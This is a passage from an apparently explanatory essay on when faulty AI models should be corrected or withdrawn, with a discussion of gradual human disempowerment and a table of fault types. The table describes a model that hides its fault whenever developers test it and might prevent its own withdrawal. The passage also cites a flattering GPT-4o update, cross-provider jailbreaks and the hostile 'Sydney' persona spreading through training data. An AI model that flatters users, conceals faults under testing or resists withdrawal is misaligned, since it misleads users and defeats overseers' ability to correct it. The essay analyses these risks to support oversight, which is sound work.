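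Filters and retraining would not help, because no model is faulty. Withdrawing a single model would not help, since companies would switch to another. Some political remedies could even make the problem worse. If the government supported people who had lost their jobs to AI, they would depend on it for income, and it would no longer need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They suggest ways to track it, such as measuring AI's share of economic output and of major corporate decisions.

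One reply is that handing work to AI doesn't by itself take power away from people. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people may keep the right to decide, other ways of doing the work, and institutions that can change the arrangement. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the scenario's assumption that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. One reason to doubt this is that consumers account for about 70% of US spending, so mass unemployment could leave AI companies' customers with much less money to spend on AI.

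Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to worsen inequality and concentrate power, but think these harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's survival. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that resilience matters for these diffuse harms as well as for catastrophes. These replies make a permanent loss of influence seem less likely, but people could still lose much of their bargaining power before they see a reason to use it.

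### Which faults call for withdrawal

| Kind of fault | Example | Most promising correction | Role of withdrawing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and local | The flattering GPT-4o update | New instructions, then the earlier version | Beside the point, apart from replacing the faulty version |
| Known and widespread | A jailbreak that works on most companies' models | Filters at every provider, and defences outside the models | Useful if harm spreads faster than the fix |
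| Unknown | Repeated harm with no identifiable cause | An earlier version, if the fault is new | Useful while engineers investigate; necessary if the harm is serious and no sound version exists |
| Resistant to repair | A dangerous model that hides its fault whenever developers test it | None that developers can rely on | Necessary, and possible only while the model can't prevent it |

Some widespread faults would survive the withdrawal of the model that first had them. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed a moody and sometimes hostile persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it online, and the posts became part of later models' training data. Kulveit and colleagues report that Meta's Llama 3.1 could take on a similar persona after a few lines of prompting. Withdrawing Bing's chatbot at that point would not have removed the persona from other models, and companies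 now usually adjust their own models to prevent it.

Withdrawal helps with unknown faults only once somebody suspects a problem. Better monitoring can therefore reduce the need for withdrawal by turning unknown faults into known ones, as happened with GPT-4o between Friday and Sunday.
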